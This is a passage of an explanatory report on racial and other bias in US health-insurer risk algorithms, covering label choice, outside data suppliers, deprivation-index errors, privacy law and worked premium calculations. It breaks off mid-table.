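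Doctors could in principle have corrected the original scores, because they made many of the enrolment decisions. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" for a similar reason, since health systems use many data elements other than cost to select patients. At this hospital, however, the extra information made little difference. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3%. Obermeyer and colleagues describe this as doctors redressing a small part of the bias, but in their own test the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.83). Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

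### The faults of the other labels

Avoidable cost reflects what a care programme can change better than total cost does. These programmes mostly work by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. But the definition in the experiment counted every emergency visit and hospital stay, including those that no programme could have prevented. To use a stricter definition, somebody would have to decide which visits were avoidable. Because the label is in dollars, a member whose hospital charges high prices also looks needier than one who gets the same care at a cheaper hospital.

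Predicting hospitalization itself removes the influence of prices but not of access to care. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* points out that an acute hospital stay often depends on access, which varies with race and income. Poor access can also raise admissions, since a person without a regular doctor may end up in hospital with something a doctor could have treated earlier. In the 2019 data, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.31 a year against 4.94) but more emergency visits (0.35 against 0.19).

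The number of active chronic conditions measures illness more directly than cost does. But a simple count gives mild high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure, and it includes only illness that a clinician has diagnosed and coded. In the British data that Jeong and colleagues used, 2.6% of non-white participants and 0.7% of white participants had blood sugar in the diabetes range but no recorded diagnosis. When the researchers trained the anaemia model on blood tests instead of diagnoses, it found 23% of unrecorded cases among men, up from 12%, and 43% among people under 55, up from 25%. An insurer that switches from cost to diagnosis codes can therefore expect to remove part of the bias, but not the part that comes from missed diagnoses.

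Even a perfect measure of illness would not identify the members whom the programme would help most. Someone with advanced cancer may be very ill but already have a team of specialists, while someone with moderately severe diabetes and no regular doctor may gain a great deal from a nurse's call. Ideally, the insurer would predict expected benefit, the difference between a member's outcome with the programme and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so ordinary claims data contain no label for benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues explain that health systems avoid this problem by assuming that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most.

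An insurer could test that assumption by offering places at random to some eligible members and comparing results for different types of member. This takes time and a large programme, and it requires denying other eligible members a place. The insurer still has to decide how to measure benefit. If it counts dollars saved, members who use little care when they are ill will appear to benefit less, because they have fewer bills to reduce.

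For any of these labels, an auditor can repeat the comparison from the 2019 study by taking members with the same score and comparing how ill they are by group. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, suggest also taking members who are equally ill and comparing how often the programme selects them by group. The second comparison includes the effects of everything that happens after scoring, such as doctors' decisions and failures to reach members by phone.

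### When the insurer keeps cost as the label

The choice of inputs matters more than usual when an insurer buys a cost model it cannot retrain, or wants one model for several purposes. Analysts often give a model every column they have, assuming that useless columns do no harm. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that extra columns can do harm when the label is only a stand-in for what the analyst wants to know.

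Suppose two members each cost their insurer $10,000 last year, and one of them lives near many more specialists. Care was easier for her to get, so she probably reached $10,000 with less illness and will probably cost more next year. If the analyst adds the number of nearby specialists to the model, the model will predict her cost more accurately, but it will also rank her above the other member, who is probably sicker.

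The general result compares a model that uses only the existing columns, X, with one that also uses an extra column, Z. Let d be the amount by which Z changes a person's prediction, and let Y be the true outcome, such as need for care. Adding Z changes the mean squared error in predicting Y by

E[d²] − 2E[Cov(d, Y | X)]

where the covariance term measures whether, among people with the same X, the changes go in the direction of the truth. The first term is positive whenever Z changes any predictions. If the changes have no relation to need, or go in the wrong direction, the whole expression is positive and the extra column makes the model worse at predicting need. The difficulty in practice is that the analyst must know how Z relates to need, which is exactly what the data do not record. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that if the label differs from the truth only by independent random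 noise, the usual advice holds and more information generally helps.

Some evidence suggests that a cost model that leaves out past costs and uses few procedure codes can avoid the gap found in 2019, though it comes from a company testing its own product. Rode and Leida work for Milliman, an actuarial firm whose risk models predict cost from diagnoses, age, sex and a few procedure codes. They scored Medicare members on their 2016 claims and counted their chronic conditions in 2017, comparing 135,247 Black members with the same number of white members of similar ages. In the top 3% of scores from the machine-learning version, Black members had 21.5 conditions on average and white members 21.7. When the researchers redrew the sample 10,000 times, the difference never exceeded 5%.

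Rode and Leida credit the choice of inputs, but the population may explain as much. Black members in this sample cost about 7% more than white members in 2017 ($978 a month against $915) and had almost the same number of coded conditions (9.4 and 9.3). On average, then, the sample did not show lower costs for Black members at equal illness, the pattern that caused the trouble at the hospital. That pattern may have been absent, or undiagnosed illness may have hidden it, since the illness counts came from claims. Rode and Leida acknowledge that they could not capture unrecorded diagnoses, and they had no laboratory results for comparing severity. They also required members to be enrolled throughout 2017, which removed most people who died that year.

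### How the industry responded

The developer's own data supported the 2019 findings. After the researchers got in touch, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a new label that combined illness with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This shows that a developer could remove most of the measured gap without rebuilding the model, though the result is less impressive because the new label included the kind of outcome that the test measured. The article describes further improvements as a goal for a future version, so it doesn't show that customers received a corrected tool.

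New York's Financial Services and Health departments wrote to the chief executive of UnitedHealth Group on the day the study appeared in print and called the results unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*.

Because the hospital's records were private, Obermeyer and colleagues published an artificial dataset modelled on them, and the study became a standard test case for methods of finding bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, for instance, presents a method that compares how well a model can learn each possible label in each racial group. The paper reports that 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white, were enough to choose the least biased of the three labels. A test that needs so few patients would be useful before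 an insurer chooses a label. But results on data from the original study do not show how common the problem is elsewhere, and the developer's national replication is better evidence of that.

Obermeyer has become optimistic, and he discussed how far the industry had come in a podcast episode, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). In written evidence to a US House committee, *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform* (2025), he argues that proper evaluation can catch and prevent racial bias, provided the test data represent the whole population and the model has not seen them before. He adds that most AI tools approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, offer few such guarantees. He co-founded a company that evaluates medical AI, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

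Obermeyer's testimony proposes that regulators ask whether an AI predicts what its maker says it does. The 2019 tool would have passed this test if its maker had said that it predicted cost. Evaluators using the test will catch a bad label only if they compare the scores with the outcome that matters for the decision, in this case illness. Obermeyer also notes that learning whether a tool improves patients' health requires a randomized trial. Nearly a third of health insurers do not regularly test their models for bias, according to Insurance Business' *Cuban-Andreessen AI spat puts health insurers' use of AI in the spotlight*.

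### When cost is the right label

A premium has to cover the bills the insurer will pay, so a model used to set premiums should predict cost. Predicting illness instead could harm the same people it would help in a care programme. In the 2019 data, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If an insurer based a group's premium only on how many chronic conditions its members had, a group of mostly Black employees would pay as much as an equally ill group of mostly white employees, even though their care cost the insurer less. Changing what the model predicts does not settle whether it is fair to charge a group less because its members are missing out on care.

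Cost is also the usual label in risk adjustment, but it works less well for groups that have received too little care, because payments based on past spending may not cover the care they need.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an insurer that said it had algorithms in "almost every aspect of our business", from care programmes to actuarial work and marketing. Using one score for all of these purposes is tempting because an insurer that already has a cost model for its actuaries can give the same scores to its nurses at almost no extra expense. Training a separate model for the nurses need not be a large project, however, because the insurer can keep the same members, inputs and training method and replace only the label, as Obermeyer and colleagues did in their experiments.

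## Checking data bought from outside suppliers

An insurer that knows its claims data miss some illness can buy more information about its members. Suppliers sell lists of the drugs a person has collected, estimates of household income, and scores for social problems such as unstable housing. This can help most with new members, who have no claims history yet. But bought data also have errors, and the insurer can't easily find them because another company collected the data. Much of what suppliers sell is external consumer data, meaning information about people that an insurer gets from outside its own applications, claims and medical records. Colorado has special rules for this kind of data.

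Most insurers rely on outside companies for at least part of their models. Of the 78 companies using AI in the NAIC survey, 43 (55%) built their models internally with outside components, 12 (15%) had a third party build them, 10 worked jointly with a third party, and eight worked alone. Humphreys again presents these shares of companies as shares of models. The figures don't show how many insurers buy data, since a component can be software. One insurer listed Impact Pro, the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, among its risk management tools.

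### Prescription histories

A prescription history can reveal an illness that began before a person joined the insurer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2008), a US consumer protection agency, described such histories in a complaint against the actuarial firm Milliman. The firm's IntelliScript profiles listed every drug a person had collected in the previous five years, with the dose, number of refills, pharmacy, and prescribing doctor's name and specialty. They also included a risk level for each drug, based on information from the insurer.

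Milliman sold the profiles to health and life insurers, according to an FTC order. The FTC also announced that a second company, Ingenix, sold similar histories, which insurers used in underwriting. The ACA has since ended such underwriting for most individual and small-group policies, but the Maryland Insurance Administration notes that level-funded plans may still underwrite on risk. When a stop-loss insurer first quotes for an employer on such a plan, it has no claims history for the group. *Stop Loss Underwriting*, a guide on a personal website, describes a review of prescription data at that point.

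Milliman also sells Curv, which scores whole groups from prescription histories and medical data without names attached. Celent's product listing, *Curv*, includes level-funded plans among the product's uses, along with life and disability underwriting. The listing is a supplier's description and doesn't show how many insurers have bought Curv. Milliman's *Observations employer stop loss market 2024 survey* (2024) covered 32 companies and found that predictive models had become more common, but most insurers still did not use them. HLTH (2026) argues that AI and additional data are making prices based on a group's own health more precise, which widens the gap between those prices and community-rated ones.

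A supplier compiles a person's history by matching purchases across many pharmacies' records, usually using details such as name and date of birth. If it joins the records of two people, the result is a "mixed file". *Class Action Claims IntelliScript Fails to Ensure Accuracy of Medical Info* reports a lawsuit that accuses Milliman of selling such files. *Milliman IntelliScript Violated Consumer Reporting Law, Class Action Says* describes a second suit, which alleges that wrong histories made people look "sickly" and led insurers to refuse them or quote higher rates. These are allegations, and an auditor would still have to measure how often mix-ups happen. People with common surnames are probably at greater risk, so the rate may differ between ethnic groups.

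Even a correct prescription history can mislead an insurer. Drugs for HIV or schizophrenia reveal a disability almost directly, but some epilepsy drugs also treat nerve pain, so a risk level attached to the drug can reflect the wrong illness. An empty history may belong to a healthy person or to someone who could not afford the medicine. Gervasi and colleagues' concern that doctors prescribe some drugs less often to minority patients also applies here. A missing prescription may lower the price of an ill person's insurance in underwriting, but it may also keep her out of a care programme.

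### Consumer and credit records

Data brokers compile files on people's homes, debts, purchases and hobbies, mostly for marketing. ProPublica's *Health Insurers Are Vacuuming Up Details About You* (2018) documented that Aetna, a health insurer, had bought data on millions of people, including gun ownership and magazine subscriptions, and merged it with its members' records. Aetna said that it used the data to predict repeat emergency visits and hospital admissions so that it could contact members, and that it did not use the data for pricing or underwriting.

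The more recent NAIC answers also show no use in prices, though they do not cover short-term plans or Medigap. Three of the 76 individual-market insurers said they were using, planning or exploring AI to build social factors into rates, and all three were still researching it. *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested* (Hilton, 2023) is not directly comparable, because it covers AI of any kind and life insurers are generally allowed to price on health.

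Data bought from outside suppliers can contain proxies for protected attributes. According to ProPublica, brokers' models treated a woman's recent change of name as a sign of a possible pregnancy or a stressful divorce. A home's value correlates with income and, in segregated cities, with race. In a 2012 project for an unnamed health insurer, the analytics company SAS tried 1,500 data elements and reported that ethnicity, television watching and mail-order purchases helped predict costs.

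*Repeatable enhancement of healthcare data with social determinants of health* (Greer, Zayas and Bhattacharyya, 2022) provides the best measurements of error. Greer and colleagues sent the names, addresses and birth dates of more than 54,000 Arkansas patients to two commercial suppliers. The supplier that offered 21 columns of data returned an income estimate for 99% of the patients, while the one that offered 842 columns returned an estimate for only 54%. Greer and colleagues then compared the two suppliers' answers on the items that both covered.

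| Item | Number of categories | How often the suppliers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | 9 | 21% |
| Children in the home | 2 | 41% |
| Home value | 6 | 56% |
| Marital status | 2 | 64% |

If both suppliers meant the same thing by household income, at least one of them was wrong about 79% of the people compared, so their error rates averaged at least about 40%. In the data on children, reversing every answer from one supplier would have raised agreement to 59%, which suggests that the two used different definitions. Suppliers can also agree and both be wrong, because they can copy the same mistake from a shared source.

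High coverage can also be misleading, because a supplier can fill gaps with estimates. The people it cannot find are unlikely to be a random sample. For example, Greer and colleagues point out that people who pay only in cash leave fewer traces in consumer databases. An insurer that treats a blank as "no problem" will repeat an error already found in claims data, where people with undiagnosed illness appear healthy.

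Suppliers told the Arkansas team that they updated their data monthly, but the researchers could not afford to buy it repeatedly to check how values changed. When ProPublica's reporter asked LexisNexis, a large data broker, for his own file, he received 182 pages with addresses going back to his childhood. Old addresses do harm only if the supplier doesn't know which one is current. It may then match a person to the wrong household or assign the wrong neighbourhood, and these errors are most likely for people who move often.

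### Social-risk scores

Some suppliers condense such records into a single score. LexisNexis told ProPublica that it used 442 non-medical attributes to predict people's health costs and risks, and that it had checked the scores against claims and clinical data, but it would not share its methods. It also said that its contracts barred insurers from using the scores in pricing, but would not provide a contract. Milliman had started using the scores, and when the reporter asked about using them to price health plans, an employee said there "could be an opportunity". The remark is evidence of interest in using the scores for pricing, but does not show that an insurer did so.

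Insurers have a reasonable case for using social data in care programmes. Claims can show that a woman stopped collecting her insulin, but not that she lost her job or cannot get to the pharmacy. Tan, Hatef and colleagues (2020) argue in *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* that social data could direct help with food or transport to people who need it, without staff having to question every patient. They cite a model that identified more than two-thirds of the Medicare patients who would not respond to automated refill reminders. An insurer could have a person call those patients instead. In the NAIC survey, 34 of the 76 individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI in work to reduce health disparities.

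Tan and colleagues found only weak evidence that social data improve predictions. Models with social factors had not outperformed models with clinical data alone. In one test of predicting referrals for social needs, the model with social factors found 67.6% of true cases, 0.1 percentage points more than without them, but the share of other patients it correctly ruled out fell by 1.9 points. Commercial results were hard to judge. For example, one developer reported success for people in the highest and lowest tenths of its scores but left out the 80% in between.

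A score can still help an insurer decide which members to ask first about their social needs. Greer and colleagues cite a finding that only 24% of hospitals and 16% of physician practices screened patients for a full set of social needs, so an insurer often has no answers from members themselves. If the score wrongly flags a member, she can say so when a nurse calls, and the mistake leads only to an unneeded phone call, whereas the same mistake in a premium would cost her money and she might never learn of it. Members whom the score misses get no call, so the insurer should also call some people with low scores to find out how many members with social needs the score is missing.

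### Neighbourhood deprivation indices

A deprivation index ranks small areas by poverty, education, housing and similar measures from the census. The best-known American index is the Area Deprivation Index, which the University of Wisconsin publishes in its Neighborhood Atlas. An analyst finds the census block group that contains a member's address and gives the member that area's rank. Medicare has used the index to adjust payments to groups of doctors and hospitals. Insurers told the NAIC that the index is one of the methods they use to infer race for bias tests.

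The published index has a known fault in its arithmetic. It combines 17 measures, each with a weight. The weights came from an analysis of standardized measures, which express each area's value as a distance from the average in units of typical spread. The score should therefore be

score = Σ wⱼ (xⱼ − mⱼ) / sⱼ

where xⱼ is the area's value on measure j, mⱼ is the average across areas, sⱼ is the standard deviation and wⱼ is the weight. The Neighborhood Atlas instead multiplies the weights by the raw values:

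score = Σ wⱼ xⱼ

Suppose home value and the poverty rate both have a weight of 0.1, ignoring the sign. A typical difference between areas might be $200,000 in home value and 10 percentage points in poverty. With raw values, the difference in home value changes the score by 20,000 and the difference in poverty changes it by 1, so poverty hardly counts. Standardizing both variables would make them count equally.

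Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, rebuilt the index with and without standardizing its components. The unstandardized version had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published index, while the standardized version had a correlation of only 0.72. The published index was in effect a weighted average of income and home values, so poor people who live among expensive homes look better off than they are. Morid, Tillman and Halperin (2025), in *Balanced Area Deprivation Index (bADI)*, give the example of the South Bronx, which is in one of the country's poorest congressional districts but ranks among the less deprived areas.

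Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) report in *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices* that the publishers had still not corrected the fault. Gladish and colleagues' corrected version of the index moved 26% of block groups by at least 20 percentile points. Standardizing accounts for only part of that change, because they also replaced weights from 1990 and outdated income thresholds. In New York State, the published index understated urban deprivation relative to rural deprivation by about 24 points, the largest gap of any state. Where the two versions differed by 20 points or more, the corrected one explained about six percentage points more of the variation in life expectancy.

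Standardizing doesn't remove every problem with house prices. A researcher quoted in the University at Albany's *Study Suggests Common Tool for Measuring Socioeconomic Disparities May be Flawed* observes that a $200,000 home means something different in New York City than it does upstate. Several versions of the index now exist, and *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* treats the Wisconsin index and a standardized one as separate measures. An auditor should find out which version a supplier sells.

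Even a better index can do harm in a model that predicts cost. Morid and colleagues, who work at Optum, tested a standardized version on the claims of one million Medicare members. After they adjusted for recorded illness, people in the most deprived areas cost less than those in the middle fifth, and people in the least deprived areas cost more. An insurer that added this index to a cost model could therefore push people from the most deprived areas down the list for a care programme, the same problem as with the number of nearby specialists.

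An area average cannot describe every resident, however the formula is corrected. Suppose the 52-year-old woman with diabetes rents a room in a neighbourhood of 400 households, where 360 have an income of $150,000 and 40, including hers, have $20,000. The average is $137,000, so the insurer's file would correctly list her area as prosperous. A model would then wrongly treat her as prosperous too, when she may be skipping insulin to pay the rent.

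Cases like hers are common. In *Comparison of Community-Level and Patient-Level Social Risk Data*, Cottrell, Hendricks and colleagues (2020) studied 36,578 patients of community health centres. Of the 10,858 who reported at least one social risk, 42% lived in neighbourhoods that did not count as disadvantaged. *Understanding individual health-related social needs in the context of area-level social determinants* found that two other indices detected only about 54% of individual needs in the Bronx, and that the Area Deprivation Index was less reliable than either.

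An area-level index may also carry more information about race than about need. *Area-level social determinants of health and individual-level social risks* examined three indices for 1.33 million patients. The scores varied by race, ethnicity and language, but differed very little between patients with and without social risks. In a population like this, the index would give a model a proxy for race but little information about who needs help.

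### Wearables and apps

Fitness trackers and health apps produce data that insurance claims don't contain, such as daily steps and hours of sleep. In the NAIC survey, 22 of the 76 individual-market insurers were using, planning or exploring AI with wearable devices. Twelve were at the research stage, ten were testing a concept and none had a system in production. Use of apps for particular conditions had gone further. One insurer said it receives analysis of members' data from Hinge Health, which offers exercise therapy, and another named Omada, whose software analyses photos of meals.

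Members usually sign up for these apps themselves, so their data should be easier to match to the insurer's records than a broker's file. The larger difficulty is that the data leave out people who lack a recent phone, cannot afford a device or distrust the insurer. The measurements can also mean different things for different people. A wheelchair user records few steps however active she is, and a night-shift worker may have irregular sleep because of her job. An auditor should compare device readings with health outcomes separately for disabled members, and check that the model does not treat missing readings as inactivity.

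### What members can see and correct

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), covers health insurers, most healthcare providers, and companies that handle medical information for them. It lets insurers use members' health information for payment and operations, including underwriting, without asking each member, but this permission does not cover genetic information in underwriting. Members may see the records an insurer uses to make decisions about them and ask for corrections.

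HIPAA does not cover a data broker's own file on someone's income and shopping. Once an insurer adds those details to a member's health record, HIPAA generally protects the insurer's copy, but correcting that copy does not correct the broker's. HIPAA also does not cover properly de-identified data or many of the apps that people download for themselves, though it usually covers an app that handles data on the insurer's behalf.

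The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers some of the data that HIPAA does not. It applies to credit reports and also to reports that companies sell for deciding whether a person qualifies for insurance. The FTC therefore treated IntelliScript profiles as consumer reports, and it acted against Milliman and Ingenix because they had not given insurers the required notice of the insurers' legal duties. Sellers of such reports must take reasonable steps to ensure accuracy and must investigate disputes. An insurer that refuses a person or charges her more because of a report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it.

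These rights depend on what the insurer does with the data. If it uses a broker's file only to decide whom a nurse should call, the file may not count as a consumer report. A neighbourhood average generally does not count, because it does not describe a particular person. ProPublica's reporter found another limit when he asked LexisNexis for any health scores it had on him. The company refused, saying it would have calculated any such scores for his insurer.

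Insurers often don't tell people about data that the FCRA doesn't cover. Of 84 companies, 30 (36%) told the NAIC that they inform consumers what such data they collect and how they use them, and 28 (33%) said they do so for marketing. Humphreys reports that 44% (37 of 84) let consumers correct the data in most areas of business. Only four companies said they don't, and the rest gave no answer, perhaps because they don't use such data. Among companies that answered, 90% allowed corrections, but consumers who don't know the data exist are unlikely to ask for them.

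State privacy laws fill some of the gaps. California lets residents find out what information many businesses hold about them and have it corrected or deleted, and other states have passed similar laws. These laws commonly exempt information that HIPAA or the FCRA already covers, and some exempt insurers altogether. Washington State has a separate law that restricts how companies outside HIPAA, including many app makers, collect and share health data. European law regulates the decision rather than the type of file. Ho and colleagues explain that it restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects and requires a simple way to challenge them.

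### Questions for a supplier

In the NAIC survey, some insurers said they send suppliers questionnaires or review their AI tools before buying, while others were still working out a process. Several relied on contracts that require the supplier to obey the law, but these do not show that the data are accurate. 85% of insurers reported no contract terms limiting disclosure to regulators, but a supplier may still refuse to show its methods to the insurer. Regulators are starting to ask for more, and minutes from NAIC (2025) describe draft questions about the checks insurers make on outside AI systems and about the types and sources of their data. Officials have also heard comments on regulating data suppliers directly, according to further minutes from NAIC (2025).

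An insurer can run many of the necessary tests itself before it signs a contract.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Where does each column come from, and which values are estimates? | A list of sources for every column, with the share of values that the supplier estimated |
| How do you match records to our members? | A trial on members who have confirmed their details, plus some invented people, whom the supplier should fail to find |
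| Whom do you miss? | Match rates by age, race, disability, language and income, calculated on the insurer's own members |
| How accurate are the values? | A comparison with members' own answers, separately for each group |
| How old are they? | A date for every value, and a second delivery months later that includes members known to have moved |
| Which version of a deprivation index do you use? | The formula and weights, and a recalculation for areas with expensive housing |
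| What did you train the score to predict, and for whom? | The label, a description of the training population, and results across the whole range of scores |
| What does the score add to our claims data? | A test of the insurer's model with and without it, judged by illness or need as well as cost |
| Could it act as a proxy for race or disability? | A test of how well the data predict each attribute, and of who gains or loses a place when the insurer removes them |
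| Which uses do the law and the contract allow? | The contract itself, and a written statement of whether the supplier accepts FCRA duties for each use |
| How can a member correct a mistake? | A trial correction that reaches the insurer's model and survives the supplier's next update |
| Will you tell us when the data or the score changes? | A record of past versions, and a contract term that requires notice before each change |

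## Turning data into underwriting decisions and premiums

A health premium is the insurer's forecast of medical bills plus running costs and profit. Under community rating, the insurer forecasts the bills of the whole pool, so a model error changes everyone's price slightly. For a larger employer, the insurer forecasts the bills of that employer's workers and their families, so an error can cost the employer tens of thousands of dollars.

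### A community-rated premium

Suppose an insurer paid $500 in claims per member per month on its individual plans in 2025 and is setting prices for 2027. It expects changes in the cost and use of care to raise claims by 8% a year, to about $583. It also expects some healthy members to drop their cover, so it adds 3% for morbidity, the general level of illness in the pool, which brings expected claims to about $600. If 80% of premiums pay for care, the average premium has to be about $750 a month.

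The insurer then applies the permitted rating factors. If the average age factor in the pool is 1.5, a 21-year-old with a factor of 1 pays $500. The 52-year-old woman with diabetes, whose factor might be 1.95, pays $975, as does a healthy non-smoker of the same age in the same area and plan. Her illness slightly raises everyone's premium, but she pays no extra charge for it.

Machine learning can help estimate the trend, morbidity and future enrolment. If a model overestimates the yearly trend by one percentage point, every premium rises by about 1.9%, or $18 a month for her. Such an error affects members of the same pool in nearly the same way. A model that set area factors would need closer checking, because it would raise prices in some places and lower them in others.

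### A premium based partly on a group's own claims

For larger employers, insurers combine the group's past claims with a standard rate. Kshirsagar, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate and Interpretable Machine Learning for Transparent Pricing of Health Insurance Plans*, give the usual formula:

expected cost = c × own claims + (1 − c) × standard rate

The standard rate, which actuaries call the manual rate, is the average cost of groups with similar members, location, industry and benefits. The weight c, called credibility, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the amount of data the group has. In the most common method, Bühlmann–Straub,

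c = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of member months (one person enrolled for one month). The constant k is large when costs vary randomly from month to month, and small when groups really do differ from one another. If k is 9,000, a group with 6,000 member months gets a weight of 40%, whether it had 1,000 members for six months or 200 members for 30 months. With 12,000 member months the weight would be 57%.

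The insurer prepares the quote several months before the new policy year starts. In the data that Kshirsagar and colleagues used, the last four months before renewal were missing, so the middle of the claims period came 16 months before the middle of the year being priced. If claims costs rise 8% a year, the insurer would raise past claims by about 11% to estimate claims for the new year.

Very large claims need separate treatment. Insurers typically count only the first $100,000 or so of one person's claims toward the group's own costs and spread the rest across all groups through a pooling charge. Suppose 100 people enrolled for five months cost $1 million, or $2,000 per member per month, and one of them accounts for $900,000. With that person's claims capped at $100,000, the group's own claims fall to $400 per member per month before the pooling charge. If each of the 100 people had cost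 $10,000, the figure would have stayed at $2,000 because no one would have exceeded the cap.

In this calculation, insurers can openly use some characteristics that they could not use for an individual policy. Kshirsagar and colleagues describe age and sex factors as legal and widely used for large groups, so a firm with many women in their late twenties may pay more than one with men of the same age. Industry factors can also act as proxies. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, notes that association health plans, which small firms and self-employed people use to buy cover together, could use members' occupations as a proxy for health. Because many occupations employ mostly one sex or a large share of one ethnic group, such factors can also indirectly reflect sex or ethnicity.

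### Adding a supplier's risk score

Suppose a group's own claims, already brought up to date, run at $600 per member per month, and the standard rate is $500. A supplier gives the group a risk score of 1.10, meaning that it expects the members to cost 10% more than average for their age and sex. The score raises the standard rate to $550. With a weight of 40% on the group's own claims, expected cost is

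0.4 × $600 + 0.6 × $550 = $570

If 85% of the premium goes to claims, the premium is $570 / 0.85, or about $671. The table shows the effect of changing only the score. The last column is for a new customer with the same standard rate but no claims history, so c is zero.

| Risk score | Standard rate after the score | Expected cost | Premium | Premium with no claims history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
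| 0.90 | $450 | $510 | $600 | $529 |
| 1.00 | $500 | $540 | $635 | $588 |
| 1.10 | $550 | $570 | $671 | $647 |
| 1.20 | $600 | $600 | $706 | $706 |
| 1.30 | $650 | $630 | $741 | $765 |

Each increase of 0.10 in the score adds about $35 to the monthly premium per member, or about $21,000 a year for a group of 50. For the new customer, the same increase adds $59, because the insurer has no past claims to weigh against the score. A supplier's mistakes therefore affect small and new groups the most.

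An insurer that starts using a score should also recalculate c, the weight it gives past claims. The score explains part of the difference between groups, which leaves less for past claims to explain, so k rises and c should fall. If the insurer keeps c at the old 40%, a group with one bad year will pay too much.

### What group underwriting models do

Actuaries have long used risk scores based on diagnoses. The Society of Actuaries' *Transforming Group Underwriting Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* explains that machine learning can add new kinds of input and combine them in non-linear ways. Kshirsagar and colleagues at the analytics company Lumiata ran the most detailed public test, using data from a large insurer for 2015 to 2017.

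They first trained a model to predict each member's monthly cost from about 4,000 inputs, including diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results and past costs, which were the strongest predictor. They averaged the predictions for each employer's members, then used a second model to adjust that average for factors such as the group's growth and its share of high-cost members. The test covered 648 employer groups with 349,715 members.

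The average error of Lumiata's model was 20% smaller than that of the insurer's own pricing model. Lumiata's model explained 33.4% of the variation, compared with 26.5% for the insurer's, but was slightly worse at ranking groups by cost. The comparison was not quite like for like, because Lumiata predicted the full price of care, while the insurer predicted only its own share after deductibles and co-payments, which may be harder to predict. The test data also came from the same period as the training data, so the test did not show how well the model would perform with new drugs or prices.

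The insurer wanted to find employer groups it could charge at least 5% less without losing money. The model found 84% of them, but about a third of the groups it picked did not qualify. Under the proposed rule, an underwriter would consider a discount when the new model predicted slower cost growth than the old one, and would do nothing when it predicted faster growth. Even a rule that only lowers prices can treat employers unequally, because some miss discounts that similar employers receive. The accuracy figures do not show whether those that miss out employ more Black, disabled or low-paid workers.

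Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows that insurers are buying such models, but it reveals little about how well they work. In the NAIC survey, companies selling group plans named Gradient AI, a supplier of underwriting software, among their risk management tools. Gradient AI's *Group Health Solutions for Associations, Trusts, MEWAs and other Pooled Risk Groups* advertises predictions based on medical, prescription and laboratory data. FF News' *Community Health Options Selects Gradient AI to Accelerate Group Health Underwriting* carries the supplier's announcement that one insurer had adopted its models for new business and renewals. Neither the product page nor the announcement gives the error rates for different kinds of workforce that a buyer would need.

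### When a score decides who gets cover

In medically underwritten products, such as short-term plans and Medigap outside its protected periods, a score can decide whether a person gets cover at all. Suppose an insurer refuses everyone with a score above 1.50. An applicant who should score 1.45 might score 1.60 and be refused because their prescription history includes someone else's heart drugs. In the group example, the same 0.15 error would raise the premium by about $53.

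Stop-loss insurers can accept an employer but set a much higher threshold for reimbursing one named worker's claims, a practice called lasering. A model that predicts large claims can help them choose which worker to single out. The employer then pays more of the cost of that worker's care, which gives it a financial reason to prefer that the worker leave.

An insurer can see when someone it accepted proves expensive, but mistaken refusals are hard to find because it never sees the later bills of people it turned away. If it retrains the model only on people it accepted, the training data contain no direct evidence about those it refused. The insurer could reduce this problem by accepting a small random sample of applicants just above the limit and comparing their costs with the predictions.

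### Bias that lowers the premium and hides the illness

Missing diagnoses do not always make insurance dearer for the people affected. Suppose a second group is exactly as ill as the one in the example, but its workers have less time off and fewer clinics nearby. Their own claims are $480 instead of $600, and because fewer of their illnesses are on record, their score is 0.95 instead of 1.10. Expected cost is

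0.4 × $480 + 0.6 × $475 = $477

and the premium is about $561, roughly $110 less per member per month than the first group pays. If these workers go on using little care, the forecast is accurate and the lower premium covers their bills.

A care programme that used the same score would miss people in the second group who need help. If these workers started to get the care they needed, their claims and score might rise to the first group's level, and their premium would go up by about 20%. An employer can therefore gain financially when its workers go without treatment. Level-funded plans can add to this incentive, since the employer may get cash back after a year of low claims (BenefitsPRO, 2026).

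Errors can also raise the premium, for instance when a supplier mixes up two people's prescription histories. Undiagnosed illness can make the premium too low at first and then raise it sharply, as when a worker's kidney disease is discovered only after an emergency admission. An auditor should therefore judge the price and the score's use in care separately, because a single "bias" figure would combine a lower premium with a disadvantage in care.

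### What insurers told regulators about pricing

The NAIC survey asked insurers whether they were using, planning or exploring AI to calculate particular components of their rates. Humphreys reports how many companies answered yes in each market. About 76 companies answered for individual plans, 65 for small groups and 64 for large groups, and 18 sold student plans.

| Component of the rate | Individual | Small group | Large group | Student |
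|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in cost and use of care | 17 | 14 | 16 | 8 |
| Risk adjustment analysis | 13 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
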